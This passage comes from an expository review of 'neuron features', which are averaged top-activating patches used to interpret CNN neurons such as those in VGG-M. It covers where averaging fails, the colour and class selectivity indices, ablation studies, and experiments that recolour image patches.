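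Suppose this neuron responds to an edge between two pixels. Half its top patches have brightnesses of (200, 50) and half have (50, 200). Its neuron feature is the average, (125, 125), a plain grey that shows no edge even though the neuron is highly selective.

Some nerve cells in the visual cortex, called complex cells, respond in a similar way. Schwartz and colleagues simulated one by squaring the outputs of two filters and adding the results. They presented 50,000 random stimuli and recorded 4,298 spikes, and the spike-triggered average was close to zero. Collecting more spikes would bring it closer to zero, because each stimulus and its negative are equally likely to cause a spike.

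Colours can mix as well as cancel. If half of a neuron's top patches are pure red, (255, 0, 0), and half are pure green, (0, 255, 0), their average is about (128, 128, 0), a dark yellow that appears in none of the patches. Weighting doesn't solve the problem. With a weight of 1 for each red patch and 0.7 for each green patch, the average would be (150, 105, 0), a brownish orange. A person or program using only the neuron feature would identify the wrong colour.

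When a cell has several filters, its spike-triggered average is a weighted sum of them and may not resemble any one of them. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell with four filters, each tuned to edges at a different angle. The average looked like a round spot with a contrasting surround and had no orientation, although every filter had one. This average is more misleading than a grey one because it looks plausible. Grouping similar patches before averaging them can help, as a later section explains.

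White noise does not prevent this kind of mixing. In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall simulated a simple cell that builds up charge, leaks some of it, and resets to zero after each spike. The reset erases the effect of earlier input, so the cell's effective filter depends on how long ago it last spiked. The spike-triggered average blended these filters and did not match the one built into the cell.

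A CNN neuron has no memory of earlier images, but max pooling has a comparable effect. The position with the largest activation changes from image to image, so a deep neuron effectively applies a different filter to each image.

### Patterns that shift between patches

If the same pattern appears at slightly different positions in different patches, the average is a blurred copy of it, and a wider spread of positions produces more blur. For example, suppose each patch contains a white line one pixel wide on a black background, and the line is equally likely to be in any of five neighbouring columns. The average is a band five pixels wide with one-fifth of the line's brightness.

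Fine patterns suffer most. If a set of smooth stripes shifts from patch to patch by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of *d* pixels, averaging multiplies the contrast of the stripes by

exp(−2π²*d*² / *P*²)

where *P* is the distance from one stripe to the next. With *d* = 2, stripes 32 pixels apart keep 93% of their contrast, stripes 8 pixels apart keep 29%, and stripes 4 pixels apart keep less than 1%. A neuron that responds to fine fur could therefore have a neuron feature that shows only a smooth patch of brown.

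The structure of VGG-M produces shifts of this kind. Each first-layer pooling window covers three positions two pixels apart, so a small pattern can move by up to 4 pixels without changing the pooled value, as long as it still produces the maximum. The second pooling step allows shifts of up to 16 pixels. Neighbouring positions on a fifth-layer map are also 16 pixels apart, so a face can be up to 8 pixels from the centre of the nearest window horizontally and vertically.

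Differences in size cause a blur that grows towards the edge. If one face is 10% larger than another and both have the same centre, a point 10 pixels from the centre moves by 1 pixel, while a point 60 pixels away moves by 6. The nose could stay fairly sharp in the average while the ears disappear. Shifts and differences in size may explain part of the blur in VGG-M's deeper neuron features, which the next section describes.

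### How quickly unshared details fade

Averaging removes whatever the patches do not have in common. Suppose that the brightness of one background pixel varies from patch to patch with a standard deviation of 60, and that the patches are independent. In an average of *n* patches, the standard deviation falls to 60 / √*n*:

| Patches | Remaining variation | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100% |
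| 25 | 12 | 20% |
| 100 | 6 | 10% |
| 400 | 3 | 5% |

Averaging 100 patches reduces the details they don't share to a tenth of their original strength, and halving that would take 400 patches. Weighting the patches by activation makes almost no difference. With weights between 0.7 and 1, a weighted average of 100 patches reduces unshared details at least as much as a plain average of 97.

Averaging removes less variation when the patches resemble one another. If the background pixel has a correlation of 0.05 between any two of the 100 patches, its variation falls to about 24% of the original instead of 10%. Content that all the patches share does not fade at all, whether or not it affects the neuron. If most photographs of cows include grass, a neuron that responds to cows will probably have a neuron feature with a green lower half.

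The same rule limits the accuracy of a spike-triggered average. Schwartz and colleagues, using a result from Paninski's 2003 analysis, explain that the angle between the estimated and true filters shrinks in proportion to √(*d* / *n*), where *d* is now the number of values in a stimulus and *n* is the number of spikes. They report that in experiments on the visual cortex of monkeys, describing a cell well typically took at least 100 spikes per value. For the 147 values of a first-layer patch in VGG-M, that would mean at least 14,700 spikes.

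A neuron feature averages at most 100 patches, but each one is far more extreme than a typical stimulus that causes a spike. If the 100 patches were white noise, selected at *k* = 4, the average of first-layer patches would be about 17 degrees from the true filter, close enough to recognise. In the fifth layer, where a patch has 57,963 values, the angle would be about 81 degrees and the picture would be almost pure noise. Photographs give much clearer pictures from so few patches because neighbouring pixels vary together, so a patch has far fewer independent details than values, although these correlations also distort the average.

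### Spike-triggered covariance

When patterns cancel in the average, the patches still contain evidence of them. Spike-triggered covariance recovers this evidence by measuring how the stimuli that caused spikes vary around their average. The researcher subtracts the average from each of these stimuli, computes the covariance matrix of what remains, and finds the directions in which the variance is higher or lower than for all stimuli. These directions are eigenvectors of the matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues.

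Suppose the inputs to the neuron that responds equally to an edge and its reverse are white noise with a variance of 1 at each pixel. If half the selected patches are near (2, −2) and half are near (−2, 2), their average is about (0, 0). Their variance along the direction (1, −1) is about 8, versus 1 for all patches, so comparing the variances identifies the edge. The comparison doesn't show which side should be bright, but either is correct for this neuron.

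The same is true of the red and green patches. Their differences from the average are about (128, −128, 0) and (−128, 128, 0), so the covariance has one strong direction, from green to red. Adding (128, −128, 0) to the dark yellow average gives red, and subtracting it gives green.

In the simulated complex cell, where the average was close to zero, Schwartz and colleagues found two directions with clearly higher variance, which together accounted for both filters. In *Isolation of Relevant Visual Features from Random Stimuli for Cortical Complex Cells*, Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002) applied this type of analysis to real complex cells in the visual cortex of cats, using random patterns of bars. Schwartz and colleagues report that covariance analysis of cells in this area also gave pairs of filters that increase a cell's response.

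The method can also detect patterns that reduce a response. In another simulation, the outputs of two filters suppressed the response to a third. The average revealed the third filter, and the two suppressive ones appeared as directions with unusually low variance. A person looking only at a set of top patches would have no obvious way to see which patterns were missing.

Covariance analysis has stricter requirements than averaging, because the stimuli must be Gaussian and not just spherically symmetric. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall explain that with Gaussian stimuli and enough data, the number of directions in which the variance changes equals the number of filters that affect the cell. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with pixels that were either black or white, the analysis found the two real suppressive filters plus two that did not exist. Photographs could easily cause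 similar errors.

The directions are also hard to interpret as images. They are always at right angles to one another, even if the neuron's real filters are not, so each may be a mixture of several filters.

The 100 patches behind a neuron feature are too few for this analysis. After subtracting their average, they can vary in at most 99 directions, so at least 48 of the 147 possible directions in the first layer of VGG-M would show zero variance just because the sample is small. Schwartz and colleagues guard against chance results by repeating the whole analysis 1,000 times with the spikes randomly shifted in time, and keeping only the directions that stand out from these random versions. An equivalent check for a neuron feature would compare it with many averages, each of 100 randomly chosen patches.

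### Noise averages in trained networks

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied spike-triggered averaging to CNNs. They trained one network on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and another on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They fed each network 1 million random patterns and averaged the patterns according to individual neurons' responses.

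The averages for the convolutional layers showed structures such as oriented edges. Borji and Lin compared the first-layer averages with the network's learned weights and describe the two as "exactly the same". The theory predicts a match in this layer, so the result is a useful check on the method. However, they judged the match by comparing pictures, and an average of a finite number of noise patterns can only approximate the weights. The deeper layers cannot be checked this way because their filters are not patterns of pixels.

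They also changed the CIFAR-10 network because some of its neurons never responded. They replaced the rule that sets negative values to zero with tanh, a smooth function that keeps negative responses. The averages for that network therefore describe neurons that behave differently from those in an ordinary CNN.

In their other main experiment, they averaged the noise images that a network assigned to each class. For a CNN with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, the averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. The averages for a logistic regression classifier, which applies just one filter per class, did not look like digits at all.

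Borji and Lin then used the averages as templates, assigning each test digit to the class whose average matched it best. This method classified 25.8% of the digits correctly with the recognisable averages from the CNN and 47.6% with the unrecognisable ones from logistic regression, compared with 10% for guessing. A picture's resemblance to a familiar object is therefore a poor measure of how much information it holds about the class.

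Photographs were harder. On CIFAR-10, the averages did not resemble their classes, although they classified 23.7% of the test images correctly. On ImageNet, using noise with some image-like structure, the best accuracy was 0.18%, against 0.1% for guessing. The network with that result assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes. The noise images were also much smaller than the images the network had learned from, so the test understates what noise could reveal. It still shows the main practical problem with noise, which is that random patterns almost never contain anything like a dog or a keyboard.

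Adding structure to the noise reduces the number of images needed. Borji and Lin built noise from combinations of edge-like patterns common in the training images, and accuracy on MNIST rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. About 100 images were enough to produce a recognisable average when they came from a generator trained briefly on digits. But the pixels in structured noise are correlated, so its averages partly reflect the images used, as averages of photographs do.

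## What neuron features showed in a trained network

Rafegas and colleagues computed neuron features for all five convolutional layers of VGG-M from its training photographs. Their 2017 survey was observational. They described and counted the trained network's neurons but did not alter the network to test what each neuron did. They report similar results for VGG-F and VGG-S, but the same laboratory trained all three networks on the same photographs, so the agreement is weak evidence about other network designs.

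### From edges to faces

In the first layer, the neuron features show oriented edges in grey and in colour. Only the grey ones vary in fineness, from thin stripes to broad ones. The colours fall along four main axes: black to white, blue to yellow, orange to cyan, and cyan to magenta. Rafegas and colleagues note that both findings resemble what vision scientists know about human sight.

Neuron features in the second layer show textures, blobs, bars and curves. From the third layer on, they show more complex things, including dog faces, human faces, cars and flowers. The same kind of object appears at several scales because the patches widen from 75 pixels in the third layer to 139 in the fifth.

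Rafegas and colleagues selected the examples by hand. They show 20 clear neuron features from each layer of VGG-M, or 100 out of 1,888 in total, and a separate group of blurred ones with no identifiable shape. They do not say how many neurons belong in each group, so the examples show that every layer has some clear neuron features but not how common they are.

They think the blur arises because the top patches of these neurons vary a great deal. The patches may show many different things, or one thing in many positions and sizes.

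Rafegas and colleagues also fed each neuron feature back into the network to see whether it activated its own neuron. Many neurons responded strongly. Mismatches became more common from the third layer to the fifth, which they attribute to growing invariance. A deeper neuron responds to more variations of its preferred pattern, so its patches line up less well. The second layer had more mismatches than the third or fourth, which they attribute to neurons that respond to textures and to the layer's many dead neurons, which no image activates.

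This check is useful but rough. A dead neuron has no top patches, so its lack of response doesn't show how good neuron features are. The activations were also scaled to a common range within each layer, so a neuron whose activations are always low could look like a mismatch even if its picture is accurate. A better comparison would divide each neuron's response to its picture by that neuron's highest activation.

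### Scoring the colours in the picture

The angle colour index measures how colourful a neuron feature is. The calculation starts by expressing each pixel in an opponent colour space, which has one axis for intensity (dark to light), one for red against green, and one for blue against yellow. Every pixel is then a point in a three-dimensional cloud. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, and the index is the angle between that direction and the intensity axis, divided by 90 degrees:

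index = (1 / 90) × arccos( **b** · **v** / (|**b**| |**v**|) )

Here **v** is the direction of greatest spread and **b** is the intensity axis. If the colours differ only in intensity, the angle is 0 degrees and the index is 0. If they differ only in hue, the angle is 90 degrees and the index is 1.

Rafegas and colleagues weight each pixel by the inverse of its standard deviation across the patches, so a pixel with a standard deviation of 20 has three times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 60. Suppose a neuron's patches all have a red mushroom cap in the centre, against different backgrounds. Without weighting, shading in the large background could outweigh the small red area. Weighting gives the cap more influence because all the patches share it.

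The background still matters in another way. The next table gives the index for pictures that contain only two pure colours and the shades between them, assuming the three opponent axes are perpendicular and equally scaled.

| Colours in the picture | Angle | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 0° | 0 |
| Black and yellow | 35° | 0.39 |
| White and red | 35° | 0.39 |
| Black and red | 55° | 0.61 |
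| Red and green | 90° | 1 |

Rafegas and colleagues plotted the hues of only those colour-selective neurons with an index of at least 0.40. A red shape on black would qualify, but the same shape on white would narrowly miss. An almost uniformly red picture could score even lower, because principal component analysis normally works with differences from the average colour, and the only differences would be slight changes in shading.

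A neuron whose top patches have many different colours also gets a low score, because the colours average to something greyish. Rafegas and colleagues intended this, since such a neuron has no single preferred colour. But the neuron might still depend on colour, responding weakly to the same patches in grey. The greyscale colour index, explained in the next section, tests for this directly.

About 40% of the neurons in the first layer were colour selective, compared with 30% in the second and about 20% in the deeper layers. Another version of the paper gives 50%, 40% and around 25%, so the decline with depth is more certain than the exact percentages. Only the proportion declines, because the deeper layers are much larger. The lower set of percentages gives roughly 38 colour-selective neurons in the first layer, 77 in the second and 300 in the other three together.

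Many of the colour-selective neurons had hues between orange and cyan, and few were near magenta. The colours of the ImageNet photographs have a similar distribution. Rafegas and colleagues say that proving the connection would take a more thorough study. The averages may simply have taken their colours from the photographs, as in the later networks that Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues examined.

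### Counting the classes among the top patches

The class selectivity index does not use the averaged picture at all. It uses the labels of the photographs that supplied the top patches, such as "ladybug" or "digital clock". The first step is to find how much each class contributes to a neuron:

share of class *c* = (sum of the weights of the patches from class *c*) / (sum of the weights of all the patches)

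The weights are the relative activations. The next step is to find *M*, the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a chosen threshold. With *N* patches, the index is:

class selectivity index = (*N* − *M*) / (*N* − 1)

The index is 1 (99 / 99) if all 100 patches come from one class and 0 if they come from 100 different classes. It is 0.61 (60 / 99) for 40 classes and 0.81 (80 / 99) for 20 classes.

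Rafegas and colleagues set the threshold to 1, so *M* counts every class that appears among the patches, and the weights don't affect the index. For example, one neuron might have 61 patches of ladybugs and 39 patches from 39 other classes. Another might have 20 classes with three patches each and 20 classes with two. Both have 40 classes and an index of 0.61, although only the first has most of its patches from one class. With a threshold of 0.6 and equal weights, ladybugs alone would be enough to reach the threshold for the first neuron, and its index would rise to 1. The second would need 20 classes and would score 0.81.

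The index also depends on how specific ImageNet's classes are. A neuron with no preference, whose 100 patches were drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes, would have patches from about 95 classes and an index of about 0.05. A neuron that responded only to dogs, and equally to each of 120 breeds (about the number in ImageNet), would have patches from about 68 breeds and an index of only 0.32, even though a person would readily call it a dog neuron. Rafegas and colleagues recognised this problem. For some neurons they showed broader categories beside the specific labels, and they suggested repeating the count with the broader categories.

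Rafegas and colleagues found that class selectivity increased with depth, the opposite of the trend for colour. They found none in the shallow layers. In the third layer, about 5% of neurons were quite selective, a few of them with an index close to 1. In the fifth layer, more than half had an index above 0.6, which corresponds to at most 40 classes, and 20% had patches from fewer than 20 classes. These values are far above what a random draw would give. They do not report the same count for an untrained network, which would show how much of the selectivity comes from training and how much from photographs of one class tending to look alike.

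A neuron can have a high class selectivity index without responding to the object named in the label, because the label belongs to the whole photograph and the patch may contain only a small part of it. Rafegas and colleagues list a "digital-clock" neuron in the second layer, where patches are 27 pixels wide and they found no general class selectivity in their survey. That neuron probably responds to something small that is common in photographs of clocks, such as a glowing bar. Backgrounds can have the same effect in deeper layers. For example, most of the patches for a neuron that responds to water might come from a few classes of fish and boats.

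### Does a sharp picture mean that a neuron stands for one thing?

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain uses localist or distributed codes. In a localist code, a single neuron stands for a single thing, such as one person's face. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity across many neurons stands for the face, and each of those neurons also helps to represent other things. Rafegas and colleagues speculated that neuron features and the class selectivity index might help to tell the two apart. A neuron with a sharp neuron feature or a high index would be closer to a localist code, and one with a blurred feature or a low index would be closer to a distributed code.

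The first layer is a problem for this idea. Its edge neurons have some of the sharpest pictures in the network, so by the first sign they should be localist. But nearly every photograph contains edges, and none of these neurons is class selective, so by the second sign they should be distributed. If "thing" means an object, "distributed" is clearly the better description.

A blurred neuron feature doesn't show that a neuron is unselective, either. A neuron that responded only to one breed of dog, in any pose and at any distance, would be a strong candidate for a localist code, but its neuron feature would be blurred because the dog's position and size would vary across the averaged patches. A direct test would compare the sharpness of each neuron feature with the neuron's class selectivity within each layer, but Rafegas and colleagues did not report one.

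The class selectivity index is the more promising of the two signs because blur does not affect it. But it only shows which photographs activate the neuron, not whether the network relies on that neuron to recognise the class. Researchers have tried to find that out by removing neurons.

### What happens when researchers remove neurons

To remove, or ablate, a neuron, researchers usually force its activation to zero at every position and measure how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer CNN trained on ImageNet. They compared the drop in performance from removing each neuron with the neuron's class selectivity, which they computed from average activations over all test images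 rather than from top patches.

Selective neurons were no more important than the others. For the digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers there was none. Removing highly selective neurons from the ImageNet network also had no greater impact than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective neurons, or on the best input for a single neuron, "may be misleading".

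Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They trained AlexNet, an earlier CNN with five convolutional layers, to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a fifth-layer neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy hides such losses because a 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

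Many other neurons had effects like the bed neuron's. For more than half the neurons in the fifth layer, removing that neuron alone lowered at least one class's score by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for waterfalls, after removing a neuron whose top images showed waterfalls. The more class-selective a neuron was, the more its removal lowered the score of the class it affected most.

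The largest of 365 changes will look impressive even if all of them are noise. To address this, Zhou and colleagues mixed the neurons of a layer into the same number of random combinations, removed one combination at a time, and again found the class with the largest loss. These losses were smaller than those from removing single neurons. This is stronger evidence for specialised roles among neurons in these networks than the individual examples are.

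After a waterfall neuron was removed, the network still recognised many waterfalls but became worse at fountains and hot springs. This is evidence against the localist idea that a single neuron stands for waterfalls and nothing else. Removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered its accuracy by 28 points on average, and accuracy on the plotted classes fell to very low levels after 10 to 15 removals. Removing random neurons made almost no difference. Each class thus depended heavily on a small group of neurons that also served related classes, an arrangement somewhere between the two codes.

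A neuron's selectivity only partly predicts which class its removal would damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the neuron's selectivity for every class. The classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

If two neurons do the same job, ablating either one may do no harm, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by adding a term to the training objective that either penalised or rewarded class selectivity. Rewarding it made every network worse. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, penalising it cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. In a larger CNN trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%.

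Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had just moved from single neurons into combinations of them, and found that it had mostly disappeared. A CNN can therefore recognise objects well with hardly any class-selective neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for anyone trying to understand a network. That seems too strong, because a network trained in the ordinary way may still use the selective neurons it has, as one did with the bed neuron.

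None of these experiments used neuron features or VGG-M, and most of them tested selectivity for classes, not for colours or shapes. The results may well differ for colours and shapes, because much of the network may depend on a first-layer edge neuron that is not selective for any class. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that removing neurons tuned to a particular orientation harmed accuracy more than removing neurons with weaker tuning.

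### Neuron features in newer networks

Few recent studies use neuron features. The clearest example, from the same research centre, is *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025), a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. The researchers used a version of CLIP that processes images with a CNN, so they could compute neuron features from the top 100 patches as before. They found a slightly smaller share of colour-selective neurons than in networks trained only to recognise objects, and suggested that learning to read text in images had displaced some of them.

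The hues of CLIP's colour-selective neurons had a correlation of 0.965 with the hues in ImageNet. Arias and colleagues attribute this to the network, but they also took the patches from ImageNet, so the correlation may reflect the patches instead, as with VGG-M.

Their most original step was to adapt the class selectivity index. They made 495,000 images of colour names written in the wrong colour on a coloured background, such as "green" in red letters on blue. On the task of naming the letters' colour, CLIP's output was correct for 2.35% of the images and matched the written word for 59.53%. They then calculated what share of each neuron's activation came from images with a given colour label. They used these shares to distinguish neurons that responded to a colour, to any written word, to one colour's name, or to a colour in all its forms (as letters, background or word). The deeper layers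 had more neurons for colour names. Neurons for a colour in all its forms appeared in shallower layers, where earlier studies had not found neurons that combined words and images.

Averaging patches would be a poor way to find neurons that respond to written words, because words of different lengths and sizes do not line up. These neurons were found using the labels, and the neuron features served as illustrations.

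Other researchers now tend to keep the top images separate. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) crops each image around the area that activated the neuron and darkens the rest. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) arranges a neuron's top 20 images in a grid, with heatmaps of the active areas, and uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether they share a single visual feature. Automated inspection weakens one of the original reasons for averaging, since a program can inspect far more patches than a person can.

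Standards of evidence have also risen. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (2025) uses one set of images to identify neurons selective for faces, bodies, places or words and another to test them, so that a chance match in the first set does not count as a finding. Rafegas and colleagues used the same images to choose the patches and to count their classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identifies class-specific neurons in an audio network, then removes them, and reports that this affects classification more than removing random neurons does.

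*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* (2026) sets the strictest requirements in recent work on colour. It proposes that an account of a neuron should be complete, open to disproof, and relevant to what the network does. It tests accounts of colour-selective neurons with ablation, artificial images, sorted photographs and changes to the input. Accounts of five neurons met all three requirements, across one CNN and two vision transformers, a newer type of network. Some of these neurons responded to a range of colours. Others were inhibited by one colour, and an average of top patches cannot show this inhibition directly.

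## Experiments that change the colours of the images

A neuron feature shows which colours were present when a neuron responded strongly, but the response may not depend on those colours. To test whether it does, researchers change the colours of the patches without changing the shapes, then run the patches through the network again.

### Turning the top patches grey

The simplest change is to remove the colour altogether. The greyscale colour index measures how much of a neuron's response disappears. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues, who credit it to Rafegas and Vanrell, define it as:

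greyscale colour index = 1 − (*w*′₁ + *w*′₂ + … + *w*′ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *w* is the relative activation of a top patch in colour and *w*′ is that of the same patch in grey. An index of 0 means the neuron responds just as strongly without colour, and an index of 1 means it stops responding.

Suppose a neuron's four top patches have activations of 10, 9, 8 and 7. Divided by the highest activation, 10, these add up to 3.4. In grey, the same patches produce activations of 4, 2, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 0.85 when divided by 10, so the index is 1 − 0.85 / 3.4 = 0.75. If the grey patches had instead produced 9.5, 9, 7.5 and 6.3, the index would be 0.05, even if the neuron feature looked very red.

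The index can be high even when a neuron responds to both red and green patches and the colours mix in its neuron feature, giving it a low angle colour index. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a sign that averaging may have hidden the neuron's colours.

The result depends partly on how the program makes an image grey. A common formula adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue, because human eyes are most sensitive to green. This can give a misleading index for a first-layer neuron that adds up red, green and blue equally and so has no colour preference. A pure blue pixel, (0, 0, 255), contributes 255 to the neuron's activation, but the formula turns it into (29, 29, 29), which contributes 87. If all the neuron's top patches were pure blue, its index would be 0.66. If they were all pure yellow, the grey versions would activate it more strongly than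 the originals, and the index would be −0.33. Few photographs contain such pure colours, so the errors are normally much smaller, but they still make a low positive index weak evidence that a neuron uses colour.

### Preferred hues and opponent colours

Rafegas and Vanrell wanted to know which colours a neuron prefers as well as whether it needs colour. In a 2017 workshop paper, they measured neurons' colour tuning and compared the results with areas of the primate visual cortex. Early neurons responded to edges between opposed colours. Beyond the first layer, neurons responded to single hues, which were spread more widely around the colour circle. In the deeper layers, neurons responded to combinations of colour and shape, such as a car's wheel, a face, or blue sky surrounding an object.

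Suppose a patch shows an object against a blue sky, and the neuron's activation falls when the whole patch turns grey. The neuron might depend on the blue of the sky, the colour of the object, or the contrast between them. The greyscale test can't distinguish these cases because the index is the same in all three.

A year later Rafegas and Vanrell published a longer study, *Color encoding in biologically-inspired convolutional neural networks* (2018). According to Flachot's doctoral thesis, *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that an average of 32% of VGG-M's neurons were colour sensitive. Many neurons in the early layers responded to opponent colours, while deeper neurons mostly responded to individual hues.

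"Opponent" has a stricter meaning in neuroscience, where it describes a cell that one stimulus excites and another inhibits. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) point out that Rafegas and Vanrell found neurons excited by two groups of images with roughly opposite hues. To call these neurons opponent, we would also need to know what inhibits them. For example, one neuron might respond to orange on the left of an edge and blue on the right, and be inhibited by the reverse. Another might respond to orange or blue anywhere, with no inhibition. Both would have top patches containing orange and blue.

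Inhibition is hard to see in a CNN because the network sets negative results to zero. An inhibiting colour has a visible effect only if something else in the image already activates the neuron.

Harris and colleagues therefore measured excitation and inhibition against a baseline, using artificial stimuli from animal experiments. They tested a range of the 2,490 networks they had trained in nine settings. Some had a bottleneck, a second layer with very few neurons. Almost all the neurons in the bottleneck became opponent both in colour and in space (excited by a pattern in one position and inhibited by it in another), and neurons in the next layer became non-opponent. Flachot objects that the test for spatial opponency used only grey stripes, which could miss a neuron that responds to an edge between two equally bright colours.

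### Why two counts of colour neurons differ

The figure of 32% is far higher than an earlier count by Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*. They found that about 7.1% of the neurons in each layer of VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-M, were colour sensitive, and reached similar conclusions for AlexNet. Flachot reports their result as under 15% in every layer, and thinks the choice of images explains the difference from 32%.

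Engilberge and colleagues tested the networks on about 3,000 photographs in 20 classes from the PASCAL VOC collection and about 15,000 in 15 matching classes from ImageNet. (Flachot describes both sets as training data, but their paper presents them as test data.) Many of the classes, such as planes and sheep, have no characteristic colour. A neuron that responds only to the yellow of a lemon might not be activated by any of these images, in colour or in grey.

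The method matters at least as much as the images. Engilberge and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all positions and all images, first in colour and then in grey, and took the difference. The greyscale colour index uses only the patches that activate the neuron most, and divides by the response in colour. These choices can reverse the order of two neurons:

| | Responds to | Activation in colour | Activation in grey | Average difference over all images | Greyscale colour index |
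|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1% of images | 10 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Neuron B | every image | 3 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Neuron A, which might detect yellow buses, loses most of its response without colour. Neuron B is about six times as sensitive as neuron A, measured by the average difference.

Their cut-off also limits the count. They called a neuron colour sensitive if its difference was more than two standard deviations from zero, with the standard deviation calculated separately for each layer. If every neuron in a layer became twice as sensitive to colour, the cut-off would double too and the count would not change. In a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, about 5% of values are past this cut-off, and in any distribution centred on zero, at most 25% can be. The differences in VGG-19 were centred close to zero, so this rule could hardly have produced an average of 32%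 with any set of images. The rule also helps to explain why the percentage barely changed from layer to layer.

Engilberge and colleagues showed the network 100 plain images, each filled with one fully saturated hue, to find which hues each colour-sensitive neuron preferred. Most neurons had one or two preferred hues. One neuron responded to nearly every hue except a narrow range, and some did not respond at all, presumably because the images had no shape or texture. Flachot makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that a neuron that detects edges between colours will hardly respond to an image of a single colour.

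Engilberge and colleagues also tried several ways of making pictures from neurons, including Zeiler and Fergus's projection. They left them out because the pictures matched the colours that activated the neurons "only spuriously". They did not report the comparison or test neuron features, but their experience is another reason to measure a neuron's colour preference instead of reading it from a picture.

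### Recolouring one part of a patch

Flachot has three objections to the way Rafegas and Vanrell studied colour:

- Their method assumes that a neuron prefers the colours of its average patch, so any colour bias in the photographs can bias the result.
- Averaging many patches can blur complicated preferences for colours and shapes, especially in the deeper layers.
- They studied only one network.

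The bias is a realistic worry because *The "super-importance of hue" in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports that the colours of objects in several image databases are overwhelmingly orangish. But the first two objections apply mainly to hues taken from a neuron feature, and less to the greyscale colour index, which depends on measured responses to separate patches.

Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, avoided averaging by working with a single patch for each neuron. They studied AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 in four steps:

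1. Find the patch that activates the neuron most among the 1.2 million ImageNet training images.
2. Divide the patch into segments of similar colour.
3. Change the hue or the chroma (strength of colour) of one segment, while keeping the pattern of light and dark.
4. Record the neuron's activation, then repeat with other colours and other segments.

The second step used k-means clustering. The program starts with a few provisional colours, assigns every pixel to the nearest one, and replaces each provisional colour with the average of its pixels. It repeats the assignment and averaging until the groups stop changing. In a patch with a red mushroom on grass, one segment would be the red cap and another the green background.

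The third step represents each pixel's colour as a brightness and a position on a colour wheel. The direction from the centre of the wheel is the hue, and the distance is the chroma. Rotating the hue by 180 degrees changes orange to blue, and reducing the chroma to zero makes the segment grey.

A simple neuron shows why changing the hue gives more information than removing it. Suppose that its activation, when one segment changes, is:

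activation = 6 + 4 × cos(angle between the segment's hue and the preferred hue)

| Colour of the segment | Activation |
|---|---|
| Preferred hue | 10 |
| Grey | 6 |
| Hue 90° away | 6 |
| Opposite hue | 2 |

If this segment holds all the colour in the patch, the greyscale colour index is 0.4. The opposite hue lowers the activation twice as much as grey does, but the greyscale test would not detect this.

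Real neurons behaved similarly. Flachot reports that a segment in the wrong hue was likely to lower a neuron's response more than the same segment in grey. Some neurons were selective for as many as three hues, each in its own segment. Others had two preferred hues within a single segment, usually about 180 degrees apart. Averaging patches could easily hide a preference for two opposite hues, because they average to grey.

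The wrong colours also made the three networks less accurate, most of all when the hue was about 90 degrees from the original. At that angle, they did worse than on grey images. Images that strongly activated colour-sensitive neurons were the most likely to be misclassified after a colour change. Based on the simple neuron above, one would expect accuracy to be lowest at 180 degrees. Neurons with two opposite preferred hues may partly explain the difference, since a hue halfway between the two activates such a neuron least. Flachot cites experiments in which people also took longer to recognise scenes in wrong colours than in grey.

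### Where the methods agree and what one patch can miss

The results agree most clearly in the first layer, because researchers can read its colour preferences directly from the weights. An earlier study in Flachot's thesis did this for 35 trained copies of AlexNet. The neurons formed two groups of roughly equal size, one responding mostly to colour and the other mostly to brightness. The colour group's share is close to the 40% or 50% that Rafegas and colleagues found in the first layer of VGG-M using neuron features.

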